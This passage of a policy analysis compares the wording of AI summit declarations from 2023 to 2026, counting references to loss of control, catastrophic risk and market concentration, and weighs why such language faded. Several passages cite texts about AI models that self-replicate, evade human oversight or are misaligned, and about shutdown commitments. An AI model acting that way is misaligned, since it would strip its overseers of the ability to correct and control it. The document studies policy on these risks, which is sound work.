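Indian officials had been more direct before the summit. AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to push global frameworks* paraphrases S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, as pointing to the risks of "unchecked concentration and misuse". According to Singh and colleagues, one of the questions India brought to the summit was who controls the foundations of AI development. India was therefore familiar with the idea, but neither of the public drafts includes it.

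The declaration calls for wider access to AI without naming the problem that access is meant to address, which is the concentration of control in a few companies. Some ways of widening access would make that concentration worse. For example, a government could give every school a free chatbot from one of the largest AI companies. Millions of children would gain access to AI, as the declaration recommends, but the company would gain users, data and a customer that would find it hard to leave. A few companies would still have at least as much control over AI as before.

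US officials at the summit promoted exports of American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" capabilities, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). This raises the same difficulty, because a country that accepted might well become more capable while depending more on American suppliers. CPPR quotes Linda Griffin, a vice president of Mozilla, as objecting that partnerships built on dependency are "not true partnerships". Mozilla held a panel on competition at the summit, which few other organizations did.

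Two passages might address concentration. One refers to "open-source AI applications", qualified by "where appropriate". But an open application can still depend on a closed model. For example, a farming advice app built with open-source software may send every question to a large company's servers, and its operator may pay for each answer. The Paris statement had referred to open models, which a country can run itself.

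The other passage is about the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation. All the declaration's endorsers "take note of" it, but Singh and colleagues count only 25 countries and organizations that endorsed the Charter itself.

During the summit, on 20 February, India also signed a text to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on minerals, chips and AI infrastructure that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains (The Asia Group, *The Big Picture*). The concern here is a different kind of concentration, namely reliance on one country. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) describes the alliance as a particularly stark example of developing countries offering their resources, land and populations to help others expand AI.

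### India's aims as host

India was the first developing country to host one of these summits, and it wanted to talk about using AI. The Atlantic Council quotes Krishnan as saying in September 2025 that AI was probably the last chance for countries like India "to truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". The summit's themes were people, planet and progress, and the organisers showed uses of AI in farming, health care, education and government.

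The earlier emphasis on frontier AI could seem remote to countries with these priorities. Few of them build advanced models, and many have too few doctors and overstretched courts. Singh and colleagues describe Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms and now being tested in Africa, as the kind of project the summit was meant to spread. These needs are a good reason to put development first, but they don't explain why the declaration has no sentence on risk, since a clinic that relies on an AI system also needs to know how it might fail.

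India also wanted investment. Companies announced more than $200 billion of it at the summit, including $110 billion from Reliance Industries over seven years and $100 billion from Adani Enterprises by 2035. Google was planning a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. A government seeking this much money from very large companies had little reason to complain about their size in the declaration. The government was also expanding its own supply of computing power, aiming for 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, by the end of 2026.

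India also wanted a long list of endorsers. On Friday 20 February, when the text had been due, Vaishnaw said that it had more than 70 signatories and that "we are just trying to maximize the number", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. By Saturday there were 88, and India had won these late endorsements without rewriting the text.

The list kept growing after the summit. The version on the foreign ministry's website has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency, for a total of 92 endorsers. Colombia seems to be the latest addition, because it is neither on the Embassy of India in Belgrade's earlier list nor among the three late endorsers that IANS named on 24 February. Singh and colleagues give a total of 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organizations twice.

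### Why the United States and the United Kingdom could sign

Michael Kratsios, the White House official who spoke for the United States in New Delhi, rejected global governance of AI. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, the American statement called instead for a mix of regulation and voluntary frameworks under national policy. The United States then endorsed a declaration on AI by 90 countries.

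There is no real contradiction, because the declaration does not govern anything. Its endorsers promise to work towards "shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty", and they recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which is close to what Washington prefers. The declaration gives the United Nations no role. It also omits the words "inclusive", "diversity" and "sustainable", subjects that commentators had linked to the American refusal in Paris. Brookings concludes that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures.

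American officials also had a commercial reason to be agreeable, since a declaration in favour of wide adoption suits a country that sells AI chips and models. Fortune quoted an American speaker who told the summit that no country could realistically build all of its AI technology alone, but that "strategic autonomy" was achievable and "America wants to help".

The British endorsement is harder to explain. In Paris, the UK had complained of too little clarity on global governance and too little attention to national security. The New Delhi text is vaguer about governance and mentions security without naming a threat, so on those grounds the UK had at least as much reason to refuse. It may have welcomed the word "secure", or found it easier to sign a text that the United States was also signing. The UK also endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, so it was not simply copying Washington.

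China endorsed the declaration but may not have done much at the summit itself. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. China had signed at Bletchley and in Paris, so its endorsement of a milder text is not surprising. Russia's endorsement is more notable, since it had endorsed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts.

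### The companies' commitments

Thirteen AI developers signed a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government drew up. The signatories include Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the Indian organizations Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. The commitments are voluntary, and the declaration does not mention them.

Under the first commitment, companies will study how people use their AI systems and publish anonymous, combined results. Officials could use these to judge how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, companies will improve how they test models in different languages and cultures, particularly those underrepresented in current tests. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code.

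Unlike the companies' Seoul pledge, neither of these commitments deals with severe risk, so Fortune's description of them as "a pair of safety commitments" is generous. A company could keep both and still release a model that it believed could help someone build a biological weapon.

The commitments could still be useful for safety. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in a language its developer has hardly tested, and better testing could reveal this. Data on use could also show whether people are handing important decisions to AI systems, the gradual route to losing control that the UK described before Bletchley. Neither benefit is certain, because each company decides what to publish, and publishing only totals to protect users' privacy may hide rare but serious misuse.

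### Wide support for a text without obligations

Singh and colleagues defend the declaration mainly by pointing to its broad support. It has far more endorsers than any earlier text in the series, including all the G7 countries, China, both Russia and Ukraine, and both Israel and Iran. The Carnegie India scholars say this shows that a developing country can set the terms of a major discussion about technology and win wide agreement to them. CPPR sees a practical advantage in letting countries choose which of the summit's voluntary projects to join, because a poor country can take part without accepting a whole system of rules.

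The main criticism, reported in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), is that the text is too generic to protect the public. Amnesty International, quoted by CPPR, complained more broadly that AI summits have produced "techno-solutionist narratives and soft governance instruments". CPPR also notes that civil society groups and labour leaders had no equivalent to the prominent forums that chief executives and heads of state had at the summit.

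The critics have the better argument about the declaration's value as an agreement on AI risk, though both sides describe the text accurately. Governments that distrust each other could all sign because the declaration required nothing of them and assigned no blame. At least 25 of its endorsers had accepted the Seoul ministers' much stronger wording on models that evade human oversight, so some governments would have accepted a warning. India might have lost a few signatures by including a sentence acknowledging that AI carries risks, though no government is on record as threatening to withhold its signature over one.

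The declaration can still influence later texts. A negotiator who wants to leave out safety can now cite a precedent with about three times as many countries as Bletchley had. Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could instead try to define "secure" and "trustworthy". Singh and colleagues suggest that it develop norms for both, and that governments discuss an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models independently. They see little interest among the leading AI countries in a global watchdog with powers like those of nuclear inspectors.

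## The three terms compared across the six texts

None of the texts that governments adopted between October 2023 and February 2026 contains the exact phrase "loss of control" or the word "existential". "Catastrophic" appears only in the Bletchley Declaration, and "market concentration" only in the Paris statement. Counting paraphrases adds a few more cases. The table has nine rows because the Hiroshima set includes two texts and the Seoul set three.

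| Text | Loss of control | Catastrophic or existential risk | Market concentration | "Risk" per 1,000 words | "Safety" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima principles, October 2023 | Absent | Absent | Absent | 13 | 4 |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Paraphrase: models "making copies of themselves" | Paraphrase: a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city" | Absent | 20 | 6 |
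| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Paraphrase: "issues of control" | Exact word: "catastrophic" | Absent | 16 | 11 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent | 6 | 12 |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent | 2 | 32 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Paraphrase: "evade human oversight" | Absent | Absent | 12 | 11 |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Absent | Absent | Paraphrase: "concentrations of technological capacity and market power" | 5 | 1 |
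| Paris statement, February 2025 | Absent | Absent | Exact phrase: "avoiding market concentration" | 1 | 5 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0 | 0 |

A paraphrase has to describe the danger itself. The Compact's calls for "human oversight" do not count as loss of control, because oversight is a safeguard against that danger. The two paraphrases in the Hiroshima code are the most doubtful entries, because the item on self-copying also covers copies that people have approved, and the destruction of a city is at the lower end of what most people would call catastrophic.

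### How the counts work

The counts cover the body of each text, including headings and any countries named in an opening sentence, but not the title or any list of signatories at the end. "Risk" includes "risks" and compounds such as "risk-based". "Safety" includes uses in names such as "AI Safety Summit", but not related words such as "safe" and "safeguards". For the Compact, the three middle columns cover the whole document, but the two rates cover only the section on AI because most of the document is about other digital subjects.

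In the UK government's published copy, the Bletchley Declaration has 1,135 words before the list of countries. It uses "risk" 18 times and "safety" 12 times, or 15.9 and 10.6 times per 1,000 words. Neither word appears in the first two paragraphs, which are mostly about AI's benefits. "Risk" appears twice in the third paragraph, five times in the fourth (on frontier AI), five times in the fifth (on international cooperation), once in the seventh (on developers' responsibilities) and five times in the agenda with its two bullet points. "Safety" appears once in each of the third to sixth paragraphs, three times in the seventh, three times in the agenda and once in each of the last two paragraphs.

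Small differences between these rates mean little. The Paris statement uses "risk" once in fewer than 800 words, so a second use would have doubled its rate. The counts also include every use of a word, whatever its meaning. In the Seoul Declaration, two of the four uses of "risk" are in the phrase "risk-based", which describes a style of regulation rather than a danger.

### A published table that exaggerates the decline

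*India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an online article about the summits, includes a keyword table that lists 82 uses of "safe" or "safety", 57 of "risk" and 44 of "frontier" for the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration contains 15, 18 and 8, respectively. If the published figures were right, these words would make up about a sixth of the declaration.

The article's Seoul figures, 26 for "risk" and 15 for "frontier", exactly match the combined totals for the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement. The counting was evidently accurate, but the table added the two documents together. The Bletchley column may also include other papers from the summit, such as the UK government's summary as chair. The article's commentary nonetheless attributes the focus on safety and risk to the declaration.

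The error changes the trend. The published counts for "risk" are 57, 26, 1 and 0, so they fall from each summit to the next. With the correct Bletchley figure they are 18, 26, 1 and 0, so the count rises in Seoul. That rise is also misleading, because the two Seoul documents together are more than twice as long as the Bletchley Declaration. The rate per 1,000 words fell from 16 at Bletchley to 11 in Seoul.

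The article also calculates that references to safety fell by 84.2% between Seoul and Paris. But the Paris statement is only about a third as long as the two Seoul documents together, and references per 1,000 words fell by about half. The article's New Delhi column mistakenly lists no words beginning with "open", although one sentence of the declaration starts with "Open-source AI applications".

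### Loss of control became more precise, then disappeared

Governments paraphrased "loss of control" three times in about seven months, mostly in technical language. The G7 wrote about "self-replicating" models, and the Bletchley signatories wrote about "alignment with human intent". The Seoul ministers used "safeguard circumvention" and "misalignment", but also the plainer "evade human oversight". Their statement is in the Australian government's collection of the summit texts.

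Technical wording is not necessarily weaker, since a laboratory can use it to decide what to test for. The ministers' account in May 2024 was the most precise of the three, so governments were describing this danger more clearly than they had at Bletchley six months earlier.

All three paraphrases leave out the possibility that people could not get control back, so loss of control looks like a malfunction that engineers will fix.

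The paraphrases came with suggested actions. The G7 asked developers to test for self-copying. At Bletchley, governments encouraged developers to be open about their plans for monitoring harmful capabilities, partly "to prevent misuse and issues of control". The Seoul ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly capable AI agents, and proposed human oversight as one safeguard. None of these firmly obliges a government to do anything, but each gives developers a reason to act.

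None of the texts after Seoul describes an AI system that might escape human oversight. The United Nations Compact still refers to human oversight three times as a safeguard, but the word "oversight" does not appear in the Paris statement or the New Delhi declaration.

### Catastrophe had almost no duty attached

The Bletchley sentence on catastrophe, which begins "There is potential for", is an observation and commits no one to preventing anything. In the next sentence, the signatories affirm that it is urgent to understand these risks and how to address them. In the following paragraph, they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. A government could therefore meet its commitment on catastrophic harm by studying it and then deciding that no action was appropriate.

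The word "severe" was more useful. In Seoul, ministers tied it to their plan for risk thresholds, and companies tied it to a promise, in the commitments AGORA reproduces, not to release a model in extreme cases. It was milder than the adjective used at Bletchley, but more depended on it. Someone who wanted governments to act on dangerous models could reasonably have preferred the Seoul wording, even though governments did not follow it up.

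That defence holds only for Seoul. The Compact, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration contain neither "catastrophic" nor "severe". The nearest later wording is the Compact's "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". That phrase identifies who faces the risks but not how bad they could be, and a delegate worried mainly about unemployment could endorse it as easily as one worried about extinction.

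### Market concentration remained an economic concern

Concentration has a different history from the other two terms. It is missing from all six texts from 2023 and May 2024, appears in the Compact in September 2024 and the Paris statement five months later, and is missing again from the New Delhi declaration.

Both texts present it as an economic problem. The Compact describes it as an obstacle to inclusion, and the AI Action Summit (2025) statement describes it as an obstacle to innovation. Neither text includes the political worries found in some of the expert reports.

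Neither passage names a company, but that is weak evidence of caution, since the Bletchley and Seoul governments did not name companies in their warnings either. Better evidence is that governments singled out AI developers as a group when asking them to test their products, but not when writing about their position in the market. On safety, the Bletchley signatories assigned responsibility to "actors developing frontier AI capabilities", and the Seoul ministers wanted to work with "organizations developing and deploying frontier AI". The passages on concentration do not specify who holds the power, or whether it comes from chips, data, models or money.

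The same concern appears more often in positive terms. The Compact includes the principle that "creativity and competition drive digital advances", and promises to help businesses benefit "regardless of size or origin". Governments and dominant companies can both support competition in this sense without agreeing that anyone has too much power.

### Terms that did better

| Term | Texts that contain it, out of nine | Missing from |
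|---|---|---|
| "Trustworthy" | 9 | None |
| "Innovation" | 9 | None |
| "Human rights" | 7 | Seoul Statement of Intent, New Delhi |
| "Digital divide" or "digital divides" | 5 | Both Hiroshima texts, Seoul Statement of Intent, New Delhi |
| "Disinformation" or "information integrity" | 4 | Hiroshima principles, all three Seoul texts, New Delhi |
| "Catastrophic" | 1 | All except Bletchley |
| "Market concentration" | 1 | All except Paris |
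| "Loss of control" | 0 | All |

"Trustworthy" and "innovation" both describe something that governments want more of. It is hard to object to trustworthy AI, and each government can decide for itself what counts as trustworthy. One ministry might require independent testing of a model before a hospital uses it, while another might accept the manufacturer's assurance. Seven of the nine texts use the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", with or without a comma before "and". The New Delhi declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, uses "secure, trustworthy and robust", which keeps "trustworthy" but drops "safe".

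The terms "digital divides" and "disinformation" both refer to problems, so positive wording cannot be the whole explanation. These problems already exist, and governments can respond with programmes that many run anyway, such as extending internet access or teaching people to check what they read online. Neither term requires a government to take a position on what future AI systems will be able to do. Both are also broad enough for opposing governments to use. For example, a democracy may associate disinformation with foreign interference in its elections, while an authoritarian government may associate it with its critics.

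These advantages do not always keep a term in the texts. Disinformation is missing from most of them, including all those from Seoul, although it was the most common concern in the 2023 survey of G7 members. Market concentration is also an existing problem that regulators know well, yet it did much worse than digital divides. This may be because closing a divide means giving people something they lack, while reducing concentration means taking something away from companies.

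### Was there a steady decline?

In the summits' main declarations, the frequency of "risk" falls from 16 per 1,000 words at Bletchley to 6 in Seoul, 1 in Paris and 0 in New Delhi. Many commentators describe this decline, and on this measure they are correct. The other figures in the table fit the pattern less neatly.

The Seoul ministers used "risk" at twice the rate their leaders had one day earlier, in a statement that 17 more countries endorsed. The G7 published its Hiroshima principles and its code on the same day in October 2023, but the principles have a rate of 13 and the code has a rate of 20. The date cannot explain either difference. The purpose of the document also matters, and the highest rates are in texts that give companies practical instructions. The companies' own Seoul commitments have a rate of 24, but they are not in the table because governments did not adopt them.

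"Safety" followed a different pattern from "risk". It was slightly more frequent in the Seoul Declaration than in the Bletchley Declaration, and it peaked at 32 per 1,000 words in the Seoul Declaration's annex, the Statement of Intent. The annex mentions "risks" only once, in a list of topics on which institutes might share information. By May 2024 "safety" had become the name of a field with its own institutes, summits and reports, and governments could use the word often without describing a danger. "Safety" was also more frequent in the Paris statement than in the Compact's AI section, partly because the Paris signatories were praising earlier summits.

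The three ideas also peaked at different times: catastrophe at Bletchley, control in Seoul, and concentration in the Compact and in Paris. No adopted text contains all three, so governments did not begin with a full set of warnings and gradually remove them. The two texts that come closest, the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration, both omit concentration.

The decline is complete only in the New Delhi declaration, which also omits terms well outside the concerns of AI safety researchers. Besides "risk" and "safety", it lacks "human rights", "privacy", "bias", "disinformation" and "digital divide". Apart from AI's demand for energy and other resources, governments left out almost every problem that an earlier text had named, whether present or distant.

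## Which actors and negotiating rules explain the losses

The best direct evidence of who controlled a declaration's wording suggests it was the host. In February 2025, France kept wording in the Paris statement that the United States wanted removed and the United Kingdom could not amend, and neither country signed. The other explanations rest mostly on comparing six sets of texts, in which the hosts, the governments in power and the number of endorsers all changed at about the same time.

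| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The host controls the first draft | Wording follows the host's interests and changes with the host | Direct, from Paris |
| The United States objected | Warnings disappear after January 2025 | Direct evidence of requests, but not that one removed a warning |
| China objected | Texts that China signed are milder | Inference |
| Developing countries had other priorities | Texts from larger forums cover access and concentration more than extreme risks | Stated priorities, but inference about wording |
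| Companies lobbied | Texts omit market concentration and firm duties | Inference |
| Larger groups agree on less | Warnings become rarer as endorsers increase | Inference |
| Officials' beliefs changed | Warnings fade as officials worry less, and return as they worry more | Officials' statements, but inference about their effect |

### Who signed and who refused

On 9 November 2026, France again brought governments and AI companies together in Paris, and the text they signed helps test these explanations. It appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and, under France's name for it, in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories want common tests for frontier models, focused on dangerous misuse and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". None of the six earlier sets contains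 that last phrase.

In the table, "signed" includes countries that endorsed a text without formally signing it, and "outside" means the country did not belong to the group that issued the text.

| Text | US | UK | France | EU | China | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
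| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not invited | Outside | Signed |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed | Signed |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | No vote | No vote | No vote | Not a member state | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Declined | Declined | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
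| Paris Call, November 2026 | Not listed | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The Dutch government's copy of the Paris Call lists nine governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and notes that the text was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy's list of urgent priorities also includes "verification", which is missing from the Canadian list, so the wording may have changed slightly while governments were still joining.

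These seven actors declined a text only three times, and there is no sign that a host then rewrote it to gain their support.

### What the host could decide

*UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reports that the Trump administration pushed to remove language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI from the Paris statement. Both words stayed in the statement's title. PYMNTS reported that a British government source had concerns about specific language that the UK could not amend. If France could keep wording it favored despite US pressure, it could presumably have kept a warning about AI as well.

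This evidence is about wording that stayed in the text, though, and there is no comparable account of France refusing a government's request to add a warning. The case for host control in New Delhi is weaker still. It is based on India's interest in investment and development, and on Carnegie India's observation that India did not push for the word "safety".

The UK, which hosted the Bletchley summit, drafted a sentence about AI systems that seek influence, but the adopted declaration omits it. Regardless of who removed it, a host that wants many countries to sign has a reason to give up some control over the text.

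Controlling the first draft mattered less at the United Nations, where the clause on concentrated market power was added to the Compact only after the zero draft. Governments could have proposed "catastrophic" or "loss of control" in the same way, but none visibly did.

### American objections before and after January 2025

Under President Biden, the United States accepted the word "catastrophic" and every paraphrase of loss of control in the six sets. After President Trump took office in January 2025, neither idea appeared in the Paris statement or the New Delhi declaration. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) described the new administration's avoidance of the word "safety" as the most notable shift in its AI policy up to then. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety".

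The change of American president fits the dates less well than it first appears. Both ideas were already missing from the Seoul leaders' declaration and every public draft of the Compact while Biden was still president. Market concentration does not fit the pattern at all, since it appeared in one text under Biden and in another under Trump. The summit host and the American government also both changed between Seoul and Paris.

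The Paris statement is also weak evidence of American power over the text. It omits existential risk, as the United States reportedly wanted, but France had little interest in mentioning it anyway.

American pressure is a more plausible explanation in New Delhi, because the declaration left out the words the United States had disliked in Paris, and the United States signed it. But no public account describes an American request, and India may have left the words out because it guessed the United States would reject them.

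### Did China want milder texts?

The texts China signed are generally milder about loss of control than those it did not sign, as would be expected if China was the obstacle. The clearest passages are in the Seoul ministers' statement and the Paris Call, and China signed neither. The pattern does not hold for catastrophe. Bletchley is the only text that uses the word "catastrophic", and both China and the United States signed it. The G7 left the word out even though no Chinese delegation was there to object.

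The pattern for loss of control depends on very few texts. China attended the ministers' sessions in Seoul but gave no public reason for staying off the list. It is unclear whether France asked China to sign the Paris Call.

Chinese policy documents give little reason to expect China to object to risk language in general. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents from China and the United States, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. They deliberately excluded international declarations, so the findings are evidence of domestic positions, and each country's diplomats may accept less risk language in international texts.

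China's conduct at the later summits does not suggest much resistance either. In Paris, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing offered to work with other countries on AI security, according to PYMNTS. China also signed the statement, which surprised some observers, according to DW. There is no public evidence that Chinese diplomats influenced the New Delhi text.

### Development priorities

Governments at the UN seem to put development first. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes consultations before the UN's first global dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in July 2026. Participants sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

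These were the priorities of governments in general, not of the G77 specifically, although most UN members belong to it. A ranking also shows only what governments want most. A health minister who cares more about getting AI into rural clinics than about AI systems escaping control may still accept a sentence about that danger. Among G77 members, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the Seoul ministers' warning about models that evade human oversight, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call.

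The G77's priorities explain what the Compact gained, a clause on concentrated market power, better than what it lost. The same priorities should have produced similar wording in New Delhi, but India left the subject out. India's interests as host, which included attracting investment from large companies, explain that text better than its G77 membership does.

### Company lobbying

Companies have an obvious reason to dislike wording about market concentration and expensive duties. They have less reason to oppose warnings about future AI, which do them little harm unless a duty comes with them. Several company leaders have issued such warnings themselves.

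The Paris Call fits this account quite well. Nine companies are on the Dutch list, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, so they were willing to sign a text with the phrase "loss of control". They also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control". The duty to support outside evaluation has more conditions, since it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with existing practice. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026). The text does not mention market concentration.

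This is only circumstantial evidence, because governments add phrases like "as appropriate" to their own commitments without help from companies. Neither published list of signatories includes Google or Meta, so the companies that signed may not be typical. The February 2025 summit statement is a stronger counterexample, because France used the summit to attract private investment and still included a phrase against market concentration.

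Published drafts do not record what companies asked for, so lobbying could have happened without appearing in them. Natorski concludes that governments still make the final decisions on international AI commitments, even when they invite many other participants. A company that wanted a phrase removed would therefore have needed a government to request its removal or a host willing to leave it out. Companies did have access to governments. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France invited the heads of several AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented.

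### Do larger groups agree on less?

Each additional government can raise another objection, so a larger group should produce a weaker text. From Bletchley to New Delhi, the number of countries endorsing the main summit text rose from 28 to about 90, with a dip in Seoul, and the warnings disappeared.

Larger groups sometimes adopted risk language that smaller groups had left out. Seven governments and the EU wrote the Hiroshima code without the word "catastrophic", but 28 countries accepted the word two days later. In Seoul, 27 countries endorsed a warning that ten of them had left out of their own declaration the day before. None of the smaller groups had mentioned concentrated market power before the UN, which has 193 members, covered it in its Compact.

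The number of signatures is also a poor measure of how many governments negotiated a text. Governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration after its wording was settled cannot have weakened it themselves, although India may have kept it mild to attract them.

Group size may still have had some effect. As the group grew, the host also changed from the UK to France and then India, and so did the American government. Six cases are too few to separate these causes.

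### Changed beliefs, and France's two texts

A general loss of belief in extreme risks does not seem to explain why governments wrote less about them. France's envoy for the 2025 summit was openly unconvinced, but the British technology secretary was worried, and scientific evidence about the risk was growing.

France's two texts allow a better test, because the host and even the president were the same.

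| | Paris statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | About 60 | Nine on the Dutch list |
| Companies as signatories | None on the corrected list | Nine on the Dutch list |
| United States | Declined | Not listed |
| China | Signed | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Absent | Exact phrase |
| "Catastrophic" or "existential" | Absent | Absent |
| Market concentration | Exact phrase | Absent |

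A fixed French preference cannot explain both columns. Concern had evidently grown in several capitals by late 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. If French officials had also become more worried, they could put that worry into the text. Host control and changed beliefs are compatible explanations, because the host's beliefs matter most when the host writes the draft.

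Too much else changed for the comparison to settle the question. The group was much smaller, neither the United States nor China signed, and the subject was narrower. After the February 2025 summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in his RUSI commentary that a single summit on extreme risks, investment and inclusion would at best produce watered-down results, and that safety needed its own process. The Paris Call is the kind of text he had in mind. It deals only with safety and security, so nobody had to trade a sentence on loss of control for one on jobs or energy. The narrow agenda may also be why language on market concentration disappeared.

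### How governments approve climate summaries

Scientists write the first drafts at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, but governments must approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line.

Governments first agree on an outline of the report. Scientists then write the report and a draft summary, governments send written comments, and the scientists revise. At the final meeting, which usually lasts about a week, delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence with the scientists on the podium. When a delegate proposes a change, the scientists judge whether it is consistent with the full report. If the dispute continues, the chair sends the objectors and the scientists to a smaller group to find wording they can all accept. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that changing a statement without the scientists'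 consent would expose the organization to severe criticism.

Governments can still cut a sentence that nobody thinks is false. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries from two rounds of reports. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%, but specific politically sensitive passages were shortened or removed. In the 2014 summary on reducing emissions, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income were removed.

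Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* describes a dispute over what the figures implied about who should act, not over the accuracy of the data. Developed countries wanted to group countries by income, while some developing countries with growing economies preferred the older division in the Kyoto Protocol, which placed obligations on developed countries. The opponents of income groups feared that negotiators would use the summary in talks on a new climate agreement. A smaller group met over three days but found no compromise, and governments deleted the material.

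Other contested findings survived. *Changing climate change* describes how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage in the 2013 summary on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. Its drafters had heard that objections were likely and had made sure the underlying chapter supported the point. Mach and colleagues found that the passage grew from 145 words to 275.

Mach and colleagues followed one summary, on the impacts of climate change, through every stage and found that 598 of its 886 revisions came before the final session and 288 during it. They attributed most of the early revisions to clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. That sympathetic reading of the motives calls for some caution, because they knew this summary particularly well and one of them, Christopher Field, had served on the IPCC's leadership body. If AI summit texts develop in a similar way, researchers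 who have only a draft from the last few days or weeks will miss most of the changes.

The IPCC also suggests that a large membership does not by itself produce vague texts. It has 195 member governments, yet its summaries contain detailed findings that some of them dislike. This is partly because a few governments do most of the talking. About 100 attend a typical approval session, and Hughes estimates that roughly 30 are core participants. In the most recent round, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

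Research on these sessions supports a milder version of the argument. De Pryck cites criticism that approval can lead to "least-common denominator generalities", and describes governments adding vague terms and qualifications until a statement becomes too generic. Adding words can therefore weaken a text. Hughes adds that skill matters as well as numbers, citing earlier research that negotiators who remember previously agreed language are the most likely to get their preferred wording into the final document.

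### The power to reject false wording

IPCC authors have two kinds of leverage that scientists lacked at the AI summits. They can refuse changes that contradict their report, and they can protest. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice in 2014, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed on wording the next day. At an approval session in 1995, Saudi Arabia objected to text that a smaller group had already settled, but gave way when it faced being the only country named in a footnote as disagreeing. Under the UN's silence procedure, a single objection like this would have stopped the draft.

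This leverage has limits. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* describes news reports that several governments weakened references to fossil fuels and meat in the 2023 summary, in some cases contrary to the scientific evidence. Approval also does not guarantee lasting support. After the United States approved the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, it asked for the record to note that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

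The AI summits separate the scientists' text from the governments' text. Governments do not approve the International AI Safety Report line by line, so they could not remove its section on loss of control. But no rule requires a summit declaration to agree with the report or even mention it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the Safety Report as the best available summary of the evidence, but argues that AI still has no process for forming a scientific consensus and that the summits are too political to provide one.

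Having scientists write the first draft would have protected more of the lost language than giving them a right to reject false wording. That right would have saved little, because the New Delhi declaration makes no claim about AI risk that a scientist could have corrected. If scientists had written the draft, anyone who wanted to leave out loss of control would have had to propose deleting it in front of them and the other governments. A host can now leave it out without asking anyone. A determined minority might still have succeeded, as the opponents of the income figures did in 2014, but the authors then published the deleted figures in *Science*, which made the removal public.

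## Where risk language survives outside declarations

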